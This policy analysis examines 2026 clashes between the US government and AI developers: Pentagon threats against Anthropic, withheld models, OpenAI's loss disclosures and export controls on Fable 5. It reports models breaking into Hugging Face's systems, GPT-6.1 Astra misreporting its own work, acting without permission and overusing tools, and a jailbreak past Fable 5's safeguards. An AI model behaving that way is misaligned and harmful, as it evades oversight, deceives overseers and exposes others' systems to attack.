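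An order to "remove safeguards" could therefore mean removing a contract term or changing behavior trained into the model. The government has a reasonable case for the first and a weaker one for the second. The military's Claude had few other safeguards to remove. Its monitoring tool could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the risk scores it recorded.

Refusing a valid order can be a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order, which can happen within days. Some companies may give in to the threat alone, though Anthropic did not. Even a company that obeyed would need time to retrain and test a model, so in a short crisis the government could get little from the Act beyond what already exists. The Act is also poorly suited to stopping work, and the government used export controls when it wanted two Anthropic models offline in June.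 According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, the government can no longer use the Act to take property because Congress let that power expire in 1953.

### Is the Act still in force?

The Act's main powers expire unless Congress renews them, which it has done at least 53 times. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts two recent lapses, one from October 1990 to August 1991 and one from October to November 2025. The first covered the whole Gulf War. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, the government cannot issue new priority-rated contracts during a lapse, but it can arguably still place rated orders under existing ones.

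Congress last set the Defense Production Act to expire on September 30, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would extend it by five years. In early September the president signed a stopgap spending law that extends several other expiring authorities until December 11, according to *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026). It is unclear whether that law also extended the Defense Production Act. The administration has treated the Act as in force. EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026) reports that Trump invoked it on October 22 to expand petroleum production. He authorized purchases and financial support but did not compel an unwilling company to do anything.

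The threat to Anthropic may have made the Act harder to renew. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act against American companies would destroy bipartisan support for it and weaken the United States in its competition with China.

### When another company will say yes

Hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the military. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei called it "safety theater" in an internal memo that the news site The Information published. He was criticizing a competitor that had just taken his customer, so his remark does not establish how much the layer restrains the military.

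The Pentagon had other willing suppliers. Rozenshtein noted before the ban that other leading companies had reportedly accepted its terms for unclassified work, and that Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work. According to the Associated Press article *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, published by Courthouse News, Anthropic was the last of its peers not supplying the military's new internal network.

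Competition thus gave the Pentagon much of what it might have sought under the Defense Production Act, without a court fight. A company that refuses loses the business but does not prevent the use it objects to. Other companies can see this, so the government may not need to threaten them.

But switching suppliers takes time. The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude, and Trump threatened Anthropic to make it help in the meantime. The government also became interested in Anthropic again when the company had a new model, Mythos, to offer. In April, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. Around the same time, according to news reports cited by Judge Lin, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it.

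In the crisis that rival states fear most, one developer would be well ahead of the others, so the government would have no equally capable alternative. Having several suppliers would also help less if people at all of them objected to the same use. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity.

### The same quarrel during a confrontation

Suppose that during a standoff, jamming had cut drones off from their operators, and the Pentagon wanted AI to direct them without human approval. Anthropic's terms would have forbidden using Claude for this, but the military would already have had its own copy of the model and could have broken the contract. Anthropic could have withheld only its help and its next model. Because the field moves fast, losing access to new models could have left the military behind within months, but the military would not have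 lost its existing capability immediately.

Amodei warned that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. If he was right, the Pentagon could not have obtained a dependable weapon by legally forcing Anthropic to supply the model. A government that mistakes a supplier's warning for political resistance may plan around a capability it does not have.

A public dispute also affects what a government can credibly threaten. If Washington hinted that it would use autonomous weapons built on Claude, its opponent could quote Anthropic on why they might not work. That could make the threat less believable, or more frightening if the opponent concluded that Washington would use the weapons anyway. Hegseth's reaction also signaled that the Pentagon was willing to lose a valued supplier during active military operations rather than accept two limits on how it used AI.

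The Pentagon had known Anthropic's position for months, whereas the Starlink outage near Kherson caught officials by surprise. It still acted inconsistently, since Hegseth was punishing the company while Michael was trying to sign a contract with it. According to Judge Lin, the government was pursuing two separate courses of action. A foreign analyst who assumed a single plan, as Jervis's ninth hypothesis predicts, might have taken the negotiations, or even the whole dispute, for a deception.

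It is hard to tell how Chinese officials interpreted the dispute. *Court rebuffs Anthropic in AI battle with Pentagon* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, covered the April ruling and described the disagreement over autonomous weapons and surveillance in neutral terms. The article shows that the dispute was public knowledge in China, but a news report is weak evidence of what officials concluded.

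They would have had reason not to see Anthropic as a restraint on American power. In his statement, Amodei spoke of defeating "our autocratic adversaries" and said the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He supported using Claude for lawful foreign intelligence. The surveillance limit protected only Americans, and the weapons limit was meant to last only until the technology and its safeguards improved.

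## Two models held back by their makers: Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra

On April 7, 2026, while suing the Pentagon, Anthropic announced its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to offer it to the general public. The company thought the model was too good at breaking into software. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done poorly in alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want. Both companies presented these decisions as their own. A foreign government could see that neither model had gone on general sale, but not what the companies were doing with them.

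### Mythos Preview, by invitation only

Foreign governments may have had some warning. According to vibecodehq's blog post *Anthropic Just Launched Project Glasswing With Claude Mythos* (2026), leaked materials had hinted at the model about two weeks earlier, in late March.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes what worried the company. In a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and it let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine.

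Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start before other developers built models with the same skills. It withheld the model from the public but gave access to 11 launch partners, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Some partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short chunks of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Amazon offered the model to approved customers through its cloud platform, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

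*Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) called Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview a departure from how companies had released such models until then. The independent software developer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). In October Anthropic loosened the restriction by opening its strongest cyber models, including a later version of Mythos, to security professionals who qualify for one of three levels of access.

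US officials knew about Mythos Preview before the public did. Anthropic wrote that it had been in "ongoing discussions" with them about what the model could do in attack and defense. The government was divided over the company at the time. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, but the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun to deploy Mythos.

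### How it could look from Beijing

A Chinese official could have explained the restricted release in at least three ways.

The simplest explanation is that Anthropic was being cautious. It found a dangerous ability in its model, gave the people who maintain the world's software time to repair it, and kept the model away from criminals in the meantime. Chinese users would benefit too, because they run Linux and many of the same programs.

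Secrecy could also explain why a company would withhold its best model. Keeping the model off the market prevents competitors from studying it or training their own models on its answers. The company's researchers can still use it, with the roughly fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic had tentatively reported. A state that fears runaway self-improvement cares far more about this internal use than about whether the public can buy the model.

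The official might also suspect that the United States was keeping a weapon for itself. Attackers can exploit a flaw until someone fixes it. In the meantime, American companies, and reportedly an American spy agency, could use a tool for finding such flaws, while nobody in China could. Anthropic would have encouraged this suspicion by naming China among the states behind past cyberattacks and writing that the US and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

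These explanations could all be true. Anthropic could have been sincerely cautious, used the model for its own research and helped the NSA in the same week. The visible facts would have been the same whichever motive mattered most.

Anthropic gave outsiders a way to check part of its story. For many flaws that were still unrepaired, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can work back from the code to the document, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone, including a rival, can recompute the code and confirm that the company already had the details in April. The hashes cannot show who else knew about the flaws, or whether anyone used them before they were repaired.

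President Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, the month after Anthropic's announcement. An adviser preparing Xi for that meeting would have had to assume that the United States had a cyber ability China lacked, and that American officials had discussed its offensive use with the company that built it. Even if Washington had wanted to keep that ability secret, Anthropic had already disclosed it. The announcement also made it harder for American negotiators to present frontier AI as purely commercial.

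By June, Chow reported, Chinese companies were trying to close the gap with Anthropic. They do not seem to have found the restriction reassuring. But they would probably have tried to catch up with any leading American model, whether or not its maker was selling it, so their efforts are little evidence of how they understood Anthropic's motives.

### OpenAI pauses, then cancels a release

In the summer before OpenAI's September decision, one of its released models, GPT-5.6 Sol, and an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the breach only a week later. OpenAI then stopped training new models for two weeks while it added monitoring and isolated its test environments more thoroughly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason for the slowdown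 in August: preliminary evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused some internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described a pause in OpenAI's frontier training and a shift of resources toward safety. This went further than withholding a product, because a frightened rival wants training itself to stop. But OpenAI was one of several American developers, and days earlier Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards were good enough to continue (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). A foreign government that cared about the most advanced American model, whoever built it, would have gained little from a pause at one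 company.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October, but on September 28 it confirmed that it would not release the model. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. But it was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

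This last detail matters to a rival because a model that works for a long time without supervision is useful for automating AI research, even if it is a poor product. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it to users" (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). That suggests OpenAI worried about internal use too, but it does not establish that the company stopped using GPT-6.1 Astra.

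OpenAI decides separately whether to use a model internally and whether to release it to customers. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and release to customers. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had described an alignment evaluation that could block a model before staff began using it. A model could therefore pass the internal test and still fail the external one. Outsiders who know only that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra cannot tell whether this happened.

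Even the press disagreed about how final the decision was. Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release, while the Associated Press called it a delay. The AP article, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), also noted that AI executives were to meet President Trump in Washington the next day. An analyst in Beijing might have suspected that the White House had asked for the announcement, or that OpenAI had timed it to influence the meeting. The timing could also have been a coincidence.

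OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra did little to reassure people who feared a race. Zeff reported that the company would focus on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

### What makes a signal costly

Governments distrust reassurances that are easy to give, because a hostile state can give them too. A costly signal is an act that would require too great a sacrifice from someone who did not mean it. The sender may make the sacrifice immediately, as when a government destroys missiles, or may ensure that it would suffer if it later broke its word.

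How much a company loses by withholding a model matters less than whether a racing company would lose more than an honest one. Suppose a company gains *v* if a rival state believes that it has stopped racing. By withholding a model, an honest company loses *a*, and a company that is secretly racing loses *b*. The rival can tell the two apart only if *a* ≤ *v* < *b*, meaning that the honest company gains at least as much as it loses, while the racing company would lose more than it gains.

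A withheld release fails this test. Both companies lose the same sales, *s*, but the racing company can do research with the computing power that would have served customers, and that research is worth some amount *r* to it. Its cost is *s* − *r*, which is lower than the honest company's cost of *s*. Even a billion dollars in lost sales would not help, because both companies would lose the same amount. If the honest company also finds a good use for the spare computing power, the two costs may be equal, but the rival still cannot tell which company is racing.

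Anthropic gave up even less, because it planned to charge its partners after the free credits ran out. It also made no binding commitment to withhold the model. It said it did not "plan" to release Mythos Preview generally, and that it hoped to offer models of that class widely once it had better safeguards. Its stated reason also flattered the company, since saying that a model is too powerful to sell is good advertising for the next one.

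OpenAI gave an embarrassing reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. It told customers, and the investors it hoped to attract in an expected stock market listing, that the new model was less honest than the old one. If it had only wanted to hide a strong model, it could have given a less embarrassing reason or said nothing, so it is more believable that OpenAI really found the model unfit for release. The admission also weakens the idea that the company was reserving the model for the military, since armed forces have little use for a system that goes beyond its instructions and misreports what it did. But a rival can learn almost nothing from the admission about whether work on the next model slowed down.

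The August pause in training comes closest to a costly signal. Two weeks without training would hurt a racing company more than an honest one, because the racing company wants speed. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. But a pause is hard to verify. A company that announces one and secretly keeps training loses nothing unless it is caught, and power use is a poor check because data centers that have stopped training can still draw power to serve customers. A longer halt would be more convincing if the company rented its training computers to outside customers under long contracts. Those customers could confirm that they had the machines, and a company that was secretly racing could hardly do without them.

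### OpenAI publishes its loss record

On November 22 OpenAI published a record of how well its models had learned in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the decision in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He acknowledged that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them. No government is known to have ordered the disclosure.

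The measure works as follows. A model reads a text it has not seen in training and, at each step, assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −log *p* over all *N* tokens:

*L* = −(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

A lower loss means better prediction. If the loss *L* uses natural logarithms, as is usual, *e*^(−*L*) is the typical probability that the model assigned to the correct token. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists several of the values, which OpenAI measured on its own internal code. The percentages below come from this formula.

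| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | usable step-by-step reasoning |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | solutions to long-open mathematical problems |
| A level still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | further abilities that would change the field |

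Pachocki does not know what those further abilities will be. He proposes that all developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and stop at each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough to continue.

METR analysed the figures within two days. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data for the released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. The chart also shows an internal model, which the calculation excludes.

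### What an intelligence service could conclude

The internal model is probably the most valuable item for a foreign intelligence service. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that it scores clearly better than GPT-6.2 Astra. Less than two months after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI therefore had a model ahead of anything it sold. The cancelled release had left open whether development was continuing, and OpenAI's disclosure of the score showed that it was. Four days before that disclosure, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had given measures of how much the company's researchers use AI agents and how this affects their work, so a service that had spent years estimating such things from chip purchases could read them on the company's website.

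It would then try to estimate the pace. If loss keeps falling at the new rate, OpenAI would take about five to six months to get from 0.76 to the range where Pachocki expects the next major abilities. At the old rate, it would take between 2.7 and 3.6 years. A government with three years can negotiate, build up its own industry and wait for better information, but one that thinks it has five months may feel it has to act on what it knows now.

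Much depends on why the trend changed, which the figures alone do not show. AI may already be speeding up AI research, which would be the beginning of what rivals fear. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed for about two years to scale up its pretraining and fixed the problem around March 2026. It then applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power it had acquired in the meantime. In that case, much of the sudden drop was catching up, and the pace should slow again. gw does not claim that this is certain, only that other explanations have to beat it. It fits the timing well, and it explains the long flat stretch before the break more easily than a steady speed-up by AI would.

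The measurement may exaggerate the change too. OpenAI split text into tokens differently for later models, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of the curve was an artifact, and OpenAI admits it tested on only a small amount of text. Mowshowitz doubts that an artifact explains the result but does not rule it out.

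Broader measures of ability had not accelerated in the same way. On December 5, METR suggested that this was because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers, so better pretraining need not improve performance on tasks by the same amount. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) states that METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that received less review than its usual reports.

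A careful analyst would also look at improvements that loss does not measure. OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but its models became far better at mathematics and programming because the company improved the later stages of training and taught them to reason at length. A foreign service that relied on loss alone would have reported in 2025 that OpenAI was making no progress. A company could also respect an agreed limit on loss while its models gained dangerous abilities through later training.

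Beijing also could not easily compare OpenAI with Chinese developers. The test text is OpenAI's private code, so neither Chinese companies nor other American ones can run their models on it. Anthropic answered on December 4 with its own curve, in a post by its chief science officer. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. Each company's figures show how its own models have changed, but a foreign government cannot use them to determine whether OpenAI or Anthropic is ahead, or by how much either leads China.

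The service would have to consider whether OpenAI had reported the numbers honestly. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed them as rare transparency, and Pachocki's point about competitors suggests that publishing them put OpenAI at a real disadvantage. But OpenAI also had something to gain, because a steep improvement is good news for a company that wants to sell shares. Outsiders cannot check the measurements, but they can watch whether OpenAI keeps updating the record. If it stopped after a year of rapid progress, they could treat that as a warning, which they could not have done before it began to publish.

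The disclosure came two days after Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. In his comments on the post, Sam Altman linked it to the White House Accords, under which American developers had agreed to establish safety standards. A Chinese analyst inclined to see a plan behind these events could easily have concluded that Washington was using OpenAI to propose a measure for the guardrails, or to show Beijing how far ahead it was.

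A better explanation, drawn from public sources, is that OpenAI probably published the figures mainly to influence other American developers. Cornelißen places Pachocki's proposal in a debate among the companies, which Anthropic's Dario Amodei had started in September by calling for a slower pace. OpenAI has said that it will develop industry standards "with or without government support". Beijing could still have read the figures two days after a summit, when officials on both sides were working out what their leaders had agreed to.

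## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners everywhere from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a license. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so that night it shut both models down for everyone. The department lifted the restriction 18 days later. The research firm Gartner, quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, called the order the first case of a government blocking an AI model that customers were already using.

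### A voluntary framework, then a release

Ten days earlier, on June 2, President Trump had signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Developers could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and could choose those partners together with officials. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. One clause provides that none of this authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An earlier version had reportedly asked for 90 days before lobbying shortened the period, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

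Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that they are the same underlying model (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for defending software. Only a small number of the partners who had received Mythos Preview could use it.

In the weeks before the release, Anthropic worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. Anthropic also says the US government explicitly approved the release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

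On June 10 Amodei published an essay calling for mandatory outside testing of frontier models. He wanted the government to have the power to block models that the tests found unacceptably risky, with protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Within two days the government had blocked two Anthropic models without such testing or protections.

### One day of phone calls

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, raised the alarm. Its researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, which is a way around the model's safeguards. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* reports that other technology executives also warned the administration. Amazon would not discuss the call,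 saying only that governments often sought its advice on security risks.

Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross were among the officials who first spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*. Amodei told them the problem was narrow and did not amount to a complete failure of the safeguards. A senior White House official later told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted by the privacy association IAPP.

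A source at Anthropic gives a different account of the day in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The source said the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without further details. The timing in the two accounts is compatible if the hours of discussion came before the ultimatum, but the accounts differ on how much Anthropic was told.

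Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a license to provide either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it. Bloomberg later reported that the letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic complied at once but called the order a misunderstanding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). Its older models stayed online.

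The order did not formally bar Americans from using Fable 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted the model withdrawn for everyone and chose export controls because Anthropic could comply only by shutting it down. The phone calls support this reading, because officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model entirely before they wrote anything about foreigners.

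### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, gave the administration's case on June 13. He wrote that a trusted partner had shown that users could get past the barrier between Fable 5 and the cyber abilities of Mythos. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying this allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the government had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. The technology site Tom's Hardware reports that Sacks also said the restriction should end once Anthropic had fixed the flaw.

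Anthropic replied that the jailbreak exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It had received only verbal evidence. It also said that no company could make a model impossible to jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every company would stop all new releases.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic tested this claim. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. If Anthropic's findings are right, cutting off Chinese users did not keep them from getting the particular results in Amazon's report, because they could have used a Chinese model instead.

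Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic. At a House hearing covered by S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call". Asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

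The officials still had a reasonable case for acting on Friday. They could not determine in one afternoon whether the reported method would lead to a broader one, and Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at breaking into software than all but the most skilled humans. The company had also acknowledged that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. An analysis in Lawfare faults the company for dismissing the concern when officials raised it.

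The next day, Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a different explanation. According to a person familiar with the matter, officials had acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5. That would explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, which the public could not use. But Semafor could not establish who had gained access or how, and Sacks made fixing the jailbreak the condition for lifting the order, although repairing Fable's safeguards would not address a foreign group's existing access to Mythos.

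Others suspected that the order came from a grudge over the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth encouraged that suspicion by writing that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon was right to remove Anthropic. The government reportedly did not at first plan to restrict comparable models. But two weeks later it also asked OpenAI to limit a release, so hostility toward Anthropic cannot be the whole explanation.

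### Export rules stretched over a model

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls what American companies may send abroad, usually through published rules and lists. It can also privately notify one company, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that a particular transaction now needs a license. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters take effect immediately, and Kessler said the bureau can send them without the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications.

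Export law also covers some transfers that never cross a border. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. For example, giving controlled chip designs to a Canadian engineer in California counts as exporting them to Canada.

The government applied both ideas to Fable 5. To do so, it had to treat use of the model as release of the technology. That is difficult to argue because users receive only answers to their questions, while the model weights stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the bureau decided in 2016 that "potential access" to a technology is not a release, and that it had classified cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The regulations also exclude from deemed exports object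 code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though skilled engineers can partly reconstruct the human-readable source code from it.

The government's best reply concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. If users can copy a model by questioning it often enough, access to it starts to resemble release. But by the same reasoning, releasing object code should count as releasing source code, because people can work out the source code from it with enough effort.

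Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have meant to control. The weights fit the law best, but ordinary users never receive them. Particular answers might count as controlled technology if they help someone build a cyberweapon, but that would justify blocking only those answers. General access to the models fits the law least. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

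Rozenshtein nevertheless found the legal basis plausible. He published on June 15, the day before Bloomberg printed the letter and revealed which two rules Lutnick had relied on. One concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered people from everywhere, including allies. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology. On June 18, four members of Congress from both parties asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether the department had followed the public notice and interagency steps that accompany that power. The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. The department withdrew the restriction a week later.

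In May 2025, Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have been a more orderly option. The rule would have put the weights of advanced models on the export control list, with published criteria, but the department called it a burden on innovation.

### Eighteen days to a settlement

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington over the first weekend and negotiated. On June 26 Lutnick allowed organizations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. According to Chatham House, every organization on the list was American. In wording published in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the license requirement if circumstances changed.

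He dropped the requirement for both models on June 30 in a third letter, which Cyber Security News quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The public regained access to Fable 5 on July 1.

In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors requests and answers, to recognize the reported method. The classifier blocks the method in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic also promised to give government testers dedicated computing power and expanded early access to new models that advance abilities relevant to national security. It would form teams to work on the government's security priorities and quickly report serious jailbreaks to officials, who had relied on Amazon to tell them about a weakness in June.

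Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale rates how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how hard it is to find. If the two sides had had such a scale in June, they could at least have argued about the same quantities.

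### What the order left running

Lutnick's letter restricted who could receive two named models. It did not limit training, computing power or what American employees did inside the company. The table shows how the legal restrictions changed.

| Activity | From June 12 | From June 26 | From June 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign customers use Fable 5 | License required | License required | Free |
| Approved US organizations let their foreign staff use Mythos 5 | License required | Free | Free |
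| Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 | License required | Free | Free |
| Anthropic's foreign staff use Fable 5 | License required | License required | Free |
| Anthropic's American staff use either model | Free | Free | Free |
| Anthropic trains new models | Free | Free | Free |

"Foreign" here excludes lawful permanent residents, so a researcher with a green card could keep using both models. A colleague on a work visa had to stop on June 12. That colleague could legally use Mythos 5 again from June 26 and Fable 5 from June 30, although the two share the same underlying model.

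Froman notes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that some of the people who had built and maintained the models were foreign nationals. Rozenshtein warned that the order might exclude the researchers who could fix the flaw. If the order had lasted, it could also have driven away the foreign talent that American AI companies depend on.

Anthropic evidently kept working on Fable 5 during the shutdown, since it trained and tested the new classifier in that time. Nothing in the order prevented its American researchers from using Mythos 5 to help build a successor. Chatham House argues more generally that restricting models around their release does not slow the frontier of development. The shutdown therefore removed the visible product but left in place most of the activity that would worry a rival afraid of runaway self-improvement. It might have slowed research somewhat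 by sidelining foreign staff, but it also freed the computing power that customers had been using.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, disclosed in July, exposed the same gap. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) observe in *Sovereign by necessity?* that regulators were focused on the terms of public release, while this failure was in how a company ran models on its own premises.

### Is this licensing?

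On June 26, the day Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned an open launch. Sam Altman said the government had requested the change, which he called "bad news." The administration gave OpenAI permission for a broad release on July 8, according to Axios. OpenAI had complied without receiving a letter, but the industry had just seen the effect of the one sent to Anthropic.

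At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward if the framework was voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's pathway.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. He accepts that officials may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. He objects to secret rules, which could let a president give early access to political friends or hold back a competitor of a company he had invested in.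 Conner does not claim that either has happened.

The administration can point to its own order, which expressly states that it does not create a license. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise describes a voluntary scheme that stops short of formal licensing, and notes that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. No published rule makes it illegal to release a model without asking first.

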